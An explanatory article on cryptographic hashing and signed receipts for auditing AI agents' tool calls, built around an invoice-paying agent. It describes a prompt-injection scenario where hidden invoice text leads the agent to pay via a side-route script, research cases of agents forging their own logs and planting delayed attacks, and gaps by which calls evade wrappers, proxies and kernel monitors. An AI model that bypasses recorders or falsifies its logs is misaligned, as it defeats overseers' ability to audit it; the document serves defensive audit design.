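# Cryptographic fingerprints of function calls for verifying the execution of AI software

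## What a signed record of function calls can show

Software that runs an AI system can record each function it calls and compute a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each record. The hash is a short, fixed-length value that changes if anyone edits the record. The software can also sign the hash with a secret key, so that someone else can check the record later, perhaps after a dispute over what the system did. Hashing and digital signatures are decades old, but applying them to the actions of AI software is newer. How much others can trust the signed record depends heavily on who can use the signing key.

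Most current work on the technique concerns AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. An agent's *harness* is the program that drives the model, carries out its actions and usually writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

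### Calls, and where they run

Take an agent that handles supplier invoices for a small firm. In one run it makes four calls:

1. It reads an invoice.
2. It looks up the supplier in the firm's own database.
3. It asks a payment gateway, a service that another company runs, to pay 4,200 euros.
4. It writes a report.

A function call runs a named piece of code on particular values, called arguments. For call 3, the name might be `send_payment`, and the arguments might be the supplier's account number, the amount and the currency. All four calls are also tool calls, which are requests that an AI agent makes to software outside the model. The model only produces text, so when that text names a tool and supplies arguments, the harness runs the matching function and returns the result to the model.

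Each tool call sets off many smaller calls. To read the invoice in call 1, the harness has to open a file. An ordinary program cannot operate the disk directly, so the harness makes a system call, a request to the *kernel*, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel checks the program's permissions, fetches the bytes and returns them. Call 3 also ends in system calls, which send a message across the network to the gateway.

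Ordinary programs run in *user space*, where the processor and the kernel stop each process (a running program) from accessing the others' memory. *Root* is the administrator's account on Linux and similar systems. A root process still runs in user space and makes system calls, but the kernel refuses few of its requests. It can read nearly any file, inspect other processes and, on many machines, load new code into the kernel. On those machines, little separates root from the kernel. The separation is stronger where the kernel accepts only code with an approved signature.

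Some papers use "kernel" to mean something other than the operating-system kernel. The "Agent Kernel" in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), for example, is an ordinary Python server without kernel privileges.

### Hashes, MACs and signatures

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called the hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is one line or a gigabyte. *Special Publication 800-175B*, a guideline from the US standards agency NIST, describes the simplest use, in which a user hashes data before storing it, hashes it again on retrieval, and compares the two values. If they match, the data has presumably not changed. If someone changes 4,200 to 42,000 in the record of call 3, the new hash will look unrelated to the old one.

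Some inputs must share a digest, because there are only 2^256 digests and more possible inputs than that. Two inputs with the same digest are called a *collision*, and finding one is hard. Among n random inputs there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^256. A search therefore needs about 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) inputs to have a roughly two in five chance of finding a match. At 10^21 hashes a second, that would take about eleven billion years.

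An attacker might instead look for a shortcut in the algorithm. SHA-256 processes its input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts test it by attacking versions with fewer. In 2024 *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reported a colliding pair that took 1.2 hours to find, and described the attack as still far from threatening the full function. By 2026 practical collisions had reached 35 steps, and theoretical attacks had reached 37 of the 64 steps. NIST's Secure Hash Standard calls finding a collision "computationally infeasible", which is an unproven judgement based on known methods and available computers.

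Anyone can compute a bare hash, so an attacker who can edit the record and the stored digest can replace both, and the comparison will still succeed. To prevent this, the defender has to keep the digest where the attacker cannot change it, or use a key.

One keyed method is the message authentication code, or MAC. The sender and intended receivers first establish a shared secret key, according to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*. They use the same key to create and check the MAC, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one. If a firm and its auditor share a key, the auditor can confirm for herself that a record came from the firm, but she can't prove it to a court because she could have created the MAC herself.

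MACs suit cases where one system checks its own work. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent issues one receipt per tool call, covering the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. If the model's answer lists five search results where the receipt has three, the software detects the mismatch. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, says these receipts use HMAC, a common MAC built from a hash function, and offer no defence against a compromised operator, because the operator's side makes them.

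The signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This matters for an audit because the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). The standard also warns that the scheme's security depends on keeping the private key secret.

A product feature called a "signature" may not let a third party verify where a record came from. Anthropic attaches signatures to blocks of its Claude models' reasoning, and Google does the same for reasoning and function calls from its Gemini 3 models. The provider's service checks these signatures when a developer sends the material back. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore describes the feature as a way for the provider to authenticate the material's integrity, and distinguishes this from provenance that a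 third party can verify.

### Four questions about a record

Suppose an auditor receives four signed records, one for each call in the invoice run, and every signature verifies. She may still want to know whether the records are unchanged, who signed them, whether they are complete and whether they are true. These questions are easy to confuse, but some are much easier to answer with cryptography than others.

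A signed record of function calls is best at showing whether the record has been changed. A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has edited the signed bytes since the signing. Whoever holds the key can still write a different version and sign that. To catch this, the auditor needs a *checkpoint*, which is a fingerprint of the whole log up to some moment, held by a party that the log's writer does not control. A hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, provides such a fingerprint.

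A valid signature on the record of call 3 shows that someone or something able to use the firm's key signed those bytes. The signer could have been the harness or an intruder on the same machine. To tell which, the auditor has to know where the key was and which software could use it, and the signature contains neither fact.

Zhao gives a short proof that cryptography alone cannot show that a record is complete. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own records but never invents any. In the invoice example, the firm claims that a manager approved every payment the agent made. In one possible history, the agent made only the four recorded calls, and a manager approved call 3. In another, it made the same four calls plus a second, unapproved payment that it never recorded. The signed records are identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only those records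 must return the same verdict for both. But the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so a rule that is never wrong cannot return "supported". Adding signatures, hash chains or checkpoints of the submitted entries does not help, because those too are identical in both histories.

This argument applies to any algorithm, however strong, so to confirm the firm's claim the auditor needs a record from somebody else, such as the gateway's list of payments. A single authenticated payment is enough to disprove the claim if no approval in a complete and independent log covers it.

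A signature establishes neither *occurrence*, that the recorded events happened, nor *completeness*, that every event was recorded. Zhao borrows this distinction from financial auditing. A signer can sign a false statement, and when Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log as it ran, the log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Even a harness that logs accurately can record only what reaches it. If the gateway replied "paid" and then failed to move the money, the record of call 3 would accurately show the reply even though the supplier was never paid.

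Cryptography alone is enough to answer the first question and part of the second. If the key holder is under suspicion, answering the first also requires a checkpoint. The other two questions require evidence from outside the record.

### The limit after a takeover

This assumes that the machine behaved the same way throughout the run, but an attacker might have taken control of it partway through. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a log designed for a machine that might be captured, with a limit that later work still accepts. Their conference paper from the year before, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains that once an attacker controls the machine, they can make it write anything, and no security measure can protect those entries. But if the machine changes its key after every entry and destroys the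 old one, the attacker cannot alter entries from before the takeover without detection.

Even that protection only makes tampering detectable, since the attacker can still delete the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. The tampering also can't be discovered until the captured machine next communicates with a trusted one. Their scheme is for machines that are not always in contact. A machine with a fast, reliable and permanent link could protect earlier entries more simply by sending each one to the trusted machine as soon as it was made.

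Suppose an attacker takes over the firm's server between calls 2 and 3. The auditor may still be able to check the records of calls 1 and 2. But the record of call 3 may show 4,200 euros going to the supplier when the server sent 42,000 somewhere else, and the record's signature will still verify. The log may not show when the takeover happened, so the auditor may need other evidence to decide which entries came before it.

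*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts the same boundary for AI agents. Its recorder publishes checkpoints at intervals. More frequent checkpoints shorten the stretch of log between the last checkpoint and a takeover, but never remove it. The paper also explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

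### Who might interfere

How far a signed record can be trusted depends on who might have wanted to falsify it and what they could access. The table lists six adversaries, from least to most powerful.

| Adversary | What it controls | What it could do in the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Misled agent | The agent's choice of calls | Pay the wrong account in call 3 because of instructions hidden in the invoice |
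| Compromised process | One program in user space, without root | Alter any log file it may write to; from inside the harness, request signatures on false records |
| Root user | Nearly all files and processes | Replace the harness, delete the log, or read a key from a file or from another process's memory |
| Compromised kernel | Every system call and all ordinary memory | Feed the harness a false invoice in call 1, or copy the key while the harness signs |
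| Someone with physical access | Disks, memory chips and wiring | Attack a separate device that holds the key out of the kernel's reach |
| The operator | The software, the keys and the choice of what to disclose | Sign two versions of the log and hand over the more convenient one |

The order is approximate, because a thief with a stolen laptop has physical access but no password, and an operator who rents cloud servers may never touch the hardware.

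Unlike in the other cases, the record of a misled agent may be entirely correct. The harness accurately logs and signs the wrong payment, so the record is good evidence of what went wrong.

The middle rows correspond to attacks that Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) considered in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* for software that monitors other software. Their weaker attacker has a malicious process without root, which can still tamper with log files and backups or trace running programs. Their stronger attacker has every privilege on the machine, including the kernel, and possibly physical access. Against the stronger attacker, they assume only that keys stay secret inside a hardware security module, a separate device that stores keys and signs with them. In effect, they shrink the *trusted computing base*, everything that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold.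 If a harness signs with a key in its own memory, that base includes the harness, every root user and the kernel.

The operator is the hardest adversary to guard against because it doesn't have to break in. Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent as well as the operator's runtime, network path and monitoring. He moves the signing key to the service that receives the call. In the invoice run, the payment gateway would sign a receipt for call 3 with its own key, which the firm never holds. This protects the most consequential of the four calls, provided the gateway is honest. Calls 1, 2 and 4 touch only the firm's own files and database, so no outside service can sign for them.

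## Choosing which calls to record and where to capture them

Software has to detect and record a call before anyone can hash or sign the record. In the invoice run, it could record calls inside the harness, in a proxy between the harness and its tools, or in the kernel. These places differ in how much of a call's meaning they capture and how easily a call can bypass them.

To compare them, suppose hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to pay someone without calling `send_payment`. The agent also has a general tool, `run_command`, which runs any command on the machine. The agent uses it to start a short script, `pay.py`, which contacts the payment gateway directly, using a password stored in one of the firm's files.

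### Inside the harness

The simplest recorder is a wrapper, a small piece of code around each function the harness can call. It records the function's name and arguments, runs the function, and records the result. It can also record events inside the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes middleware that writes a record whenever an agent's working state changes, such as when the harness compresses a long conversation into a summary or rolls back to an earlier point. If the agent took the supplier's account number from a faulty summary instead of the invoice, a log of tool calls alone would not explain the mistake.

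A wrapper records only calls to the functions it wraps. For the side route, it would record `run_command("python pay.py")` and whatever text the script printed, but not the payment itself. The auditor also has to trust the harness to leave the wrapper running, and a faulty or malicious harness can drop calls from the log.

An agent can sometimes alter its log without compromising the harness. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), whatever the model outputs runs with the privileges of the user who started the agent, so the agent's own tools can edit a log that the harness keeps in that user's files. In the paper's experiments on three command-line agents, a resumed session accepted a forged record as genuine. The paper lists creating a log that the agent cannot write to as an open problem.

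### Between the agent and its tools

Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard message format in which each request names a tool and gives its arguments. A proxy on this connection can record the request and the reply without changing the harness or the tool.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy of this kind that starts the tool server (the program that carries out the calls) as its own child process. It first removes the signing secrets from the settings that the child would inherit, so that a compromised server can't read them there and forge receipts. It then sorts each call into one of four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool ran and reported an error, the server rejected the request before running anything, or the server crashed partway through. The proxy marks a crashed call as executed but failed. That label can be misleading for a payment,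 because the server may have crashed after the gateway accepted the money.

A proxy misses any call that doesn't go through it. It would miss call 1 if the harness opens the invoice with its own built-in function, and `pay.py`, which connects directly to the gateway. *Mandato* (2026) closes the second gap by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity. If the gateway did the same, it would reject the script even though the script has the right password. This works as long as nothing else can use the proxy's private key. Whoever administers the proxy can still turn off its recording, so a proxy on the agent's machine offers little protection against a root user there.

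### In the kernel

Both the harness and `pay.py` must make system calls to open files, start programs and use the network, so a recorder in the kernel can observe both, whatever tool started the script.

Linux has a built-in audit system that can record system calls. According to SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit*, the kernel part intercepts system calls and records the relevant ones, and a user-space program called `auditd` writes the records to disk. An administrator chooses which calls to record by loading rules, such as "record every attempt to open a file in this directory".

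Programs make so many system calls that it matters which ones are recorded. The kernel evaluates the rules at every system call of every program, according to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, so a long list of rules slows the whole machine. Rules for watching files, according to the same page, leave out the read and write calls themselves because they would overwhelm the log. The kernel instead checks the access a program requests when it opens a file. For call 1, such a rule would show that the harness opened the invoice for reading, but not which parts it read.

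The kernel holds finished records in a queue until `auditd` collects them. If the queue stays full, the kernel by default prints a warning, discards records, and counts how many it lost. An administrator can make it halt the machine instead, but SUSE notes that the halt is immediate and does not save the latest records to disk. An auditor should ask for the count of lost records, since a gap in the log may be due to load rather than tampering.

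Root can lock the audit rules so that nobody can change them until the machine restarts. This stops an intruder from switching off a rule unnoticed, but it doesn't protect the log files from root.

The newer method is *eBPF*, which lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel. Each program attaches to a *hook*, a point such as the start of a system call, and runs whenever execution reaches it. Some hooks, called uprobes, are placed on functions in user-space programs, so an eBPF program can observe more than system calls.

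A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the machine, so a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs. The kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*, explains that the verifier simulates the instructions along the program's possible paths and tracks the type and range of values each register (a small storage slot in the processor) could hold. It rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it or accesses memory outside the area it is allowed to use. It also makes sure that the program always finishes.

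These checks protect the kernel from the recorder but don't ensure that the recorder's output is accurate or complete. The *eBPF Documentation* warns that the verifier is "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". The verifier would accept a well-formed program that failed to record any connections to the payment gateway.

Loading an eBPF program normally requires root or the `CAP_BPF` permission. Linux divides root's powers into such permissions, and another, `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL`, allows a process to turn off kernel auditing (*capabilities(7)*). An auditor who relies on kernel records should find out which processes on the machine held these permissions.

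An eBPF program passes its events to user space through a shared data structure, often a ring buffer, which is a fixed-size queue. An ordinary program reads the events from the buffer and stores them. If that program falls behind, the buffer fills and events are lost. The kernel logger Nitro was designed to reduce this loss.

### One payment, four records

The kernel is the hardest of the three places to bypass, but its records are also the hardest to interpret. The table shows what each method might record for call 3. The proxy row applies if the firm reaches the gateway through an MCP server, and the other rows apply if it connects directly.

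| Capture point | Record of call 3 |
|---|---|
| Wrapper in the harness | `send_payment(account="NL02…", amount=4200, currency="EUR")`, result `"paid"` |
| MCP proxy | The same name and arguments as they crossed the connection, the reply, and the outcome "executed, succeeded" |
| Linux audit | `syscall=42 success=yes a0=7 a1=7ffc2a10 a2=10 comm="python3"`, followed by `syscall=1 exit=612 a0=7 a1=55d0c3e0 a2=264 comm="python3"` |
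| eBPF uprobe on the encryption library | The request to the gateway before encryption, including the account and the amount |

In the audit lines, system call 42 opens a connection and system call 1 writes data to it. The fields `a0` to `a2` are the arguments in hexadecimal. The 7 identifies the connection, and 264 is the length of the message, which is 612 bytes in decimal. The long values are addresses in the harness's memory that held the contents at the time of the call. Another record gives the gateway's network address. The auditor learns that a Python program connected to the gateway and sent it 612 bytes, but a payment to a different account could produce the same lines.

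The uprobe recovers the contents by copying them just before the library encrypts them, but it works only on the library it is attached to. If `pay.py` used its own encryption code, the probe would record nothing, although the system calls would still appear.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a record with full contents rarely explains why the agent acted. For the side route, the explanation is in the hidden text the model read, so an auditor needs a way to connect that text to the later system calls.

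### Pairing the model's messages with system calls

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, attempted this connection without changing the agent. Their tool places uprobes on the functions that send and receive encrypted data, so it captures the agent's conversation with its language model as plain text. Other eBPF programs record system calls that open files, start programs and make connections. A user-space program then joins the two streams using three clues:

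- whether the process that made the system call descends from the agent
- whether the call came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call's arguments

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether it looks suspicious.

In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page where a hidden prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as an attack. In other tests, the tool revealed an agent stuck repeating the same failing search and a team of six agents blocking one another's access to files. These are single demonstrations,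 and the paper doesn't report how often the tool misses attacks or raises false alarms. The tool slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, over three runs each.

The clues about timing and descent work poorly when an attack is delayed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a script to run an hour later. The system's scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, then runs the script, which gives an attacker control of the machine. By then AgentSight's time window has long closed. The paper argues this from AgentSight's design and leaves a side-by-side test on such attacks to future work.

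Their own tool gives each exchange with the model a label and keeps it in the kernel. The label passes to any file the agent writes, and from there to any process that opens the file. In their test, the label linked the delayed attack to the exchange that planted it. The tool increased running times by up to 8%. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

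### Following files from one process to another

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows an agent's influence through files but ignores the conversation with the model. Every process and file has a mark of 0 or 1, and the agent's process starts at 1. The mark spreads from a process to a child it starts or a file it writes, from a file to a process that reads it, and from a child back to its parent when the child ends.

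The paper writes all the marks at time t as a row of zeros and ones, τ(t), and each event as a matrix C(t) with a single 1 that links the source to the destination. The update is

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of "times" and "plus", and ∨ means "or". In words, the destination gets a mark if the source has one, and no event removes a mark. The actual program never builds the matrix and simply updates one mark at a time.

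The fourth case is deliberately broad. A parent gets a mark when its child ends, even if the parent used nothing the child produced, so a mark shows only possible influence.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden by having an agent's script write and rename a file, which an unrelated monitoring program then read. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own software reports, could not trace the chain past the file. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the full chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines. The researchers designed the script to produce that chain, so the result confirms that the four rules work as intended but provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The slowdown ranged from 0.2% on one machine, too small to distinguish from random variation, to 3.5% on the other.

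Agent-Warden would not record call 3, because it covers only processes and ordinary files and leaves network connections to future work. It also misses programs that change a file by mapping it into memory, and those that use `io_uring`, a Linux interface for submitting file and network operations in batches. The audit system has a separate rule list for `io_uring`, which an administrator has to fill in. Restarting the machine erases the marks on files.

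Cui and colleagues state that they trust the kernel and the privileged program that loads their recorder. Zheng and colleagues call the interfaces they monitor "tamper-proof". That is true against an agent confined to user space, but an intruder with root could stop the recorder. Neither paper describes signing the records or linking them with hashes.

### Choosing the point

The side route suggests recording at a point that every consequential call must pass through. The firm first has to decide which calls are consequential. These include making payments, deleting data and sending data outside the firm. They also include starting a program or scheduling a job, since the new program can do any of the others.

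For payments, the firm can create such a point by putting a proxy on a separate machine and having the gateway accept requests only from that proxy. The proxy's record then includes the account and the amount, and `pay.py` can't bypass the proxy. If the gateway doesn't enforce this restriction, the firm can use a firewall that the agent's machine doesn't control to block every route from that machine to the gateway except through the proxy.

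Calls 1 and 4 read and write local files, and the kernel is the only point that every program on the machine must pass through to reach those files. An audit rule on the invoice and report folders would cover both calls with little overhead. The database in call 2 can keep its own query log, because every query has to reach it. The harness should still record all four calls, since its log is the easiest to read and the only one likely to include the agent's stated reasons. However, an auditor should treat that log as a claim to check against the other records.

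## Computing the fingerprint of one call

After the proxy captures call 3, it has to compute a fingerprint that an auditor can recompute later, perhaps with different software. It selects the fields to record, writes them in *canonical form* (a single agreed sequence of bytes), hashes those bytes and signs them. Most of the design choices are about which fields to record and how to define their canonical form.

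In 2026, several developers proposed formats for *receipts*, which are signed records of agents' calls. The receipts in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) record whether a policy allowed a call. Those in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) record an attempted action and whether it succeeded. Those in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) record a finished call, with hashes of its input and output.

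All three are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. They are individual proposals, not standards, and each expires after six months unless its author updates it.

### Choosing the fields

The table lists what a full record of call 3 might contain.

| Field | Value for call 3 | Why an auditor would want it |
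|---|---|---|
| Caller | The invoice agent, acting for the accounts department | To know whose authority the agent used |
| Function name and version | `send_payment`, version 2.3 | Another version might read the amount as cents |
| Hash of the code called | Digest of the files that implement `send_payment` | Someone might change the code but keep the version number |
| Arguments | Account, 4,200, EUR | To compare the payment with the invoice |
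| Result or error | "paid" | To tell an accepted payment from a refused one |
| Sequence number | 3 | To tell two identical payments apart |
| Time | When the proxy sent the request and received the reply | To match the call with a bank statement |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the hash of the policy | To check which limits applied to the agent |

The XAIP format has no sequence numbers, and xkumakichi acknowledges that two calls with the same details, finishing in the same millisecond after the same delay, would produce identical receipts. The signatures would match too, because all three drafts use the Ed25519 signature scheme, which always produces the same signature from the same key and message. An auditor with two such receipts could not tell whether the agent made the call twice or someone copied one receipt. Sahu requires an identifier that is unique within the log, and Signet,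 a tool that signs MCP calls, adds a random value to each receipt. Both methods distinguish identical calls, but only a sequence number leaves a visible gap when a record is missing.

The caller's name and the time are only claims by the signer, and anyone who controls the signing software can falsify both.

A policy decision may depend on someone else's approval. Farley lets a receipt include a signed statement from another party, such as a manager who authorized a payment. The auditor has to obtain that party's public key separately and confirm that the receipt's signer doesn't control it. Otherwise the signer could approve its own payment. The manager's signature covers only the statement, not the rest of the receipt, so if the statement doesn't identify the payment, the firm could attach the same approval to another payment.

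None of the three drafts defines a field for the hash of the called code. XAIP signs only the tool's name, so two versions with the same name cannot be told apart. Farley specifies how to hash the files that make up a policy, and the same method would work for code. The method hashes each file separately, lists the file names and hashes in name order, and hashes the list. Joining the files before hashing would be a mistake, because files containing "ab" and "c" would produce the same bytes as files containing "a" and "bc". The firm can hash its own `send_payment` function this way, but not the software on the gateway's servers.

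### One record, many possible bytes

A hash function takes bytes as input, and JSON, the text format that MCP and many other tools use, allows many ways to write the same record. Suppose the supplier is called Café Nord. The standard JSON encoders in Python and JavaScript might write part of the record for call 3 like this:

```
{"payee": "Caf\u00e9 Nord", "amount": 4200.0, "currency": "EUR"}
{"currency":"EUR","amount":4200,"payee":"Café Nord"}
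```

The Python line is 64 bytes long and the JavaScript line is 53. The programs added the keys in different orders. Python also put spaces after the punctuation, kept the decimal point and replaced the "é" with an escape code. A JavaScript program would read the same values from both lines, but the lines would have unrelated SHA-256 digests. An auditor who recomputed the fingerprint with the other encoder might wrongly conclude that someone had altered the record.

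Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, set rules that remove these differences. The encoder omits spaces between elements, sorts the keys, writes numbers as JavaScript does and stores the text as UTF-8, a common way of turning characters into bytes. Both lines then become:

```
{"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR","payee":"Café Nord"}
```

Calls containing different numbers can still have the same fingerprint, because JCS treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent every integer above 2^53. A program that reads 9007199254740993 this way rounds it to 9007199254740992, so if the firm stored account numbers as JSON numbers, payments to those two accounts could have the same fingerprint. Rundgren and colleagues require text strings for numbers that don't fit, and note that rounding makes floating-point values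 poorly suited to money. Sahu advises using strings or integers in a stated small unit. The proxy could therefore record the amount in call 3 as "4200.00", or as 420000 cents.

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same on screen but have different bytes. JCS leaves the text as it is, so they also have different hashes. xkumakichi forbids verifiers from converting one to the other before checking a signature, and warns that genuine receipts will fail if a storage system does so. Dates can cause a similar problem. In an example from Rundgren and colleagues, a program reads a time ending in `10Z` as a date and writes it back ending in `10.000Z`, so the signature no longer verifies even though the time is the same.

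A canonical form can also fail by giving different values the same bytes. When an XAIP input or output is plain text, the format hashes the text without quotation marks, so the text "4200" and the number 4200 have the same hash. The hash alone doesn't show which one the tool received.

### The same record in CBOR

CBOR, which Bormann describes in RFC 8949, is a binary format with a data model similar to JSON's. Like JSON, it allows several encodings of one value. The integer 4200 can be `19 10 68` or, with unnecessary zeros, `1a 00 00 10 68`. If two encoders made different choices, the hashes would differ.

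The standard's rules for deterministic encoding settle such choices. According to an IETF draft that summarizes them, the rules generally require an encoder to use the preferred encoding of each value, state the length of each list or map at its start, and sort map keys by their encoded bytes. The integer 4200 must therefore take the three-byte form.

The short record takes 41 bytes in deterministic CBOR and 53 in JCS. In CBOR, its keys appear in the order payee, amount, currency, because the first byte of each encoded key contains the key's length. The two formats therefore give the same record different fingerprints, so a receipt has to identify which format it uses.

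CBOR also distinguishes integers from floating-point numbers. Under the basic rules, 4200.0 becomes `f9 6c 1a`, while JCS writes both 4200 and 4200.0 as `4200`. A firm that chose CBOR would have to specify one type for the amount field, or two honest programs could still compute different fingerprints for the same call.

Even sorting the keys has caused confusion. ImperialViolet (2022) found that the section on canonical CBOR in the older specification was ambiguous. Docs.rs' *KeyOrder*, a documentation page for a software library, explains that RFC 8949 defines two key orders. One compares the encoded keys byte by byte, and the other puts shorter encoded keys first. The keys 100 and −1 encode as `18 64` and `20`, so the first order starts with 100 and the second with −1. The documentation page reverses these two results.

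CBOR's specification, RFC 8949, is on the IETF's standards track, while JCS's, RFC 8785, is an independent informational publication. An IETF (2025) working draft clarifies CBOR's deterministic rules without changing them. JCS is probably more convenient for the invoice agent, because the agent's tool calls are already JSON and people can read the signed record. CBOR is a better choice for records with raw binary data or very large integers.

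Another option is to keep the exact bytes that the signer signed and send them to the auditor, who can then check the signature without rebuilding them. Rundgren and colleagues mention JSON Web Signature, an existing standard that packages the data as encoded text for this purpose. The auditor would still need a canonical form to compare fingerprints that two programs computed independently for the same call.

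### Hashing and signing the bytes

Once the record is in canonical form, the proxy computes its SHA-256 hash, which is the call's fingerprint. The proxy also signs the record with Ed25519, which hashes its input internally, so it signs the canonical bytes and not the fingerprint. An early version of Farley's draft described signing the bytes in some sections and signing their hash in another, although a signature made by one method does not verify by the other. The next version corrected this after a reader noticed it.

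The proxy signs the record and then attaches the signature, because a signature cannot be part of the data it covers. To check it, the auditor removes the signature, rebuilds the canonical bytes and verifies the signature against them with the proxy's public key. She has to get that key from a source other than the receipt, since a forger could put a new key in the receipt and sign with it.

She should also check which fields the signature covers. XAIP receipts can include a tool description that neither party signs, so anyone who handles the receipt can change the description without detection.

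### Hiding the arguments

The firm may want to give its receipts to outsiders without revealing whom it paid or how much. It can replace the arguments with their hash, as XAIP does for both inputs and outputs, but a bare hash doesn't hide a value that someone can guess.

Suppose a competitor has the receipt for call 3 and knows the supplier's account number from an old invoice. The payment is in whole euros and no more than 10,000, so there are 10,000 possible amounts. The competitor hashes the arguments with an amount of 1, compares the result with the receipt, and repeats this for 2, 3 and so on until the hashes match at 4,200. An ordinary computer can try all 10,000 in a fraction of a second. If there were also 50 possible suppliers and three currencies, the search would take at most 1.5 million hashes, which is still very quick. xkumakichi warns that anyone with a candidate value can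 test it in this way.

The usual remedy is a *salt*, a random value that the proxy hashes together with the arguments. Farley describes an optional method that requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each hidden field. With 2^128 possible salts, the competitor can no longer test a guess about the amount. The firm later gives the auditor the arguments and the salt, and she checks that they produce the hash in the receipt. The firm can't substitute another amount without finding a collision.

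The salt has to stay secret until then. A password database usually stores the salt beside the hash, and the salt still forces an attacker to guess each password separately. But if a receipt included its salt, the competitor could find the amount with 10,000 trials as before. The firm also has to keep the salts for as long as it keeps the receipts. An auditor should treat a missing salt as missing evidence, since a firm could falsely claim to have lost the salt for an embarrassing payment.

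The proxy could instead use a keyed hash such as HMAC, which needs only one secret for the whole log, but anyone who receives the key to check one payment can test guesses about all the others. Identical arguments also produce identical hashes, which reveals repeated payments unless the proxy includes the sequence number. Separate salts avoid both problems and let the firm disclose one field at a time.

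Salts make it harder for two parties to compare records. XAIP leaves them out so that different programs get the same hash from the same input. Two parties could instead share a salt privately, which would keep their hashes comparable and still hide the input from outsiders.

A hash also offers no privacy if the receipt contains the original data. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, but the draft has an optional field that previews the first 256 characters of a tool's input or output. All of call 3's arguments would fit in that field, so the firm should leave it out.

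### Signing before the call and after it

The proxy can sign the request before it contacts the gateway, or sign the result afterwards. Each choice leaves a gap.

A signature on a request proves that the caller intended the call, but not that the call was executed. Signet signs each call before forwarding it, and its developers state that this does not prove the server received the request or acted on it. A signed policy decision has the same limit, since an "allow" receipt records what Farley calls "permission, not performance". An auditor who finds such a receipt for call 3 knows that the policy permitted the payment, but the proxy could have crashed before sending the call.

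If the proxy signs only the result, a crash can leave a payment with no receipt, because the gateway might accept the payment just before the proxy fails. Sahu's format and XAIP both record whether the call succeeded, so their receipts can't be created until the call ends.

Signing both closes most of this gap, provided that the result identifies its request. In the example below, H is SHA-256, C(x) is the canonical form of x, and S(x) is a signature on C(x) with the proxy's private key. The proxy first hides the arguments a with a random salt s:

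h_a = H(C({"name": "arguments", "salt": s, "value": a}))

The field name is there so that nobody can present a hidden result as hidden arguments. The proxy then builds the request record q from these fields:

- the run's identifier and the sequence number 3
- the caller
- `send_payment`, its version and the hash of its code
- the hidden arguments h_a
- the time t₁
- the policy decision and the hash of the policy

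It computes the fingerprint f_q = H(C(q)) and the signature S(q), and saves the record and signature to disk. Only then does it send the payment request. When the gateway replies, the proxy hides the reply b in the same way, with a new salt s′:

h_b = H(C({"name": "result", "salt": s′, "value": b}))

The result record e contains the run's identifier, the sequence number, f_q, the outcome, h_b and the time t₂. The proxy computes f_e = H(C(e)) and the signature S(e), and saves the record and signature.

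Because e contains f_q, it belongs to exactly one request. If someone changes the account number in a, the hash h_a no longer matches. Updating h_a changes q, so S(q) fails. Someone with the signing key could sign the new q, but its fingerprint would no longer match the f_q in e, so they would also have to sign a new e. If q has no matching e, the auditor knows that the proxy prepared a payment but didn't record the outcome, and she can ask the gateway what happened.

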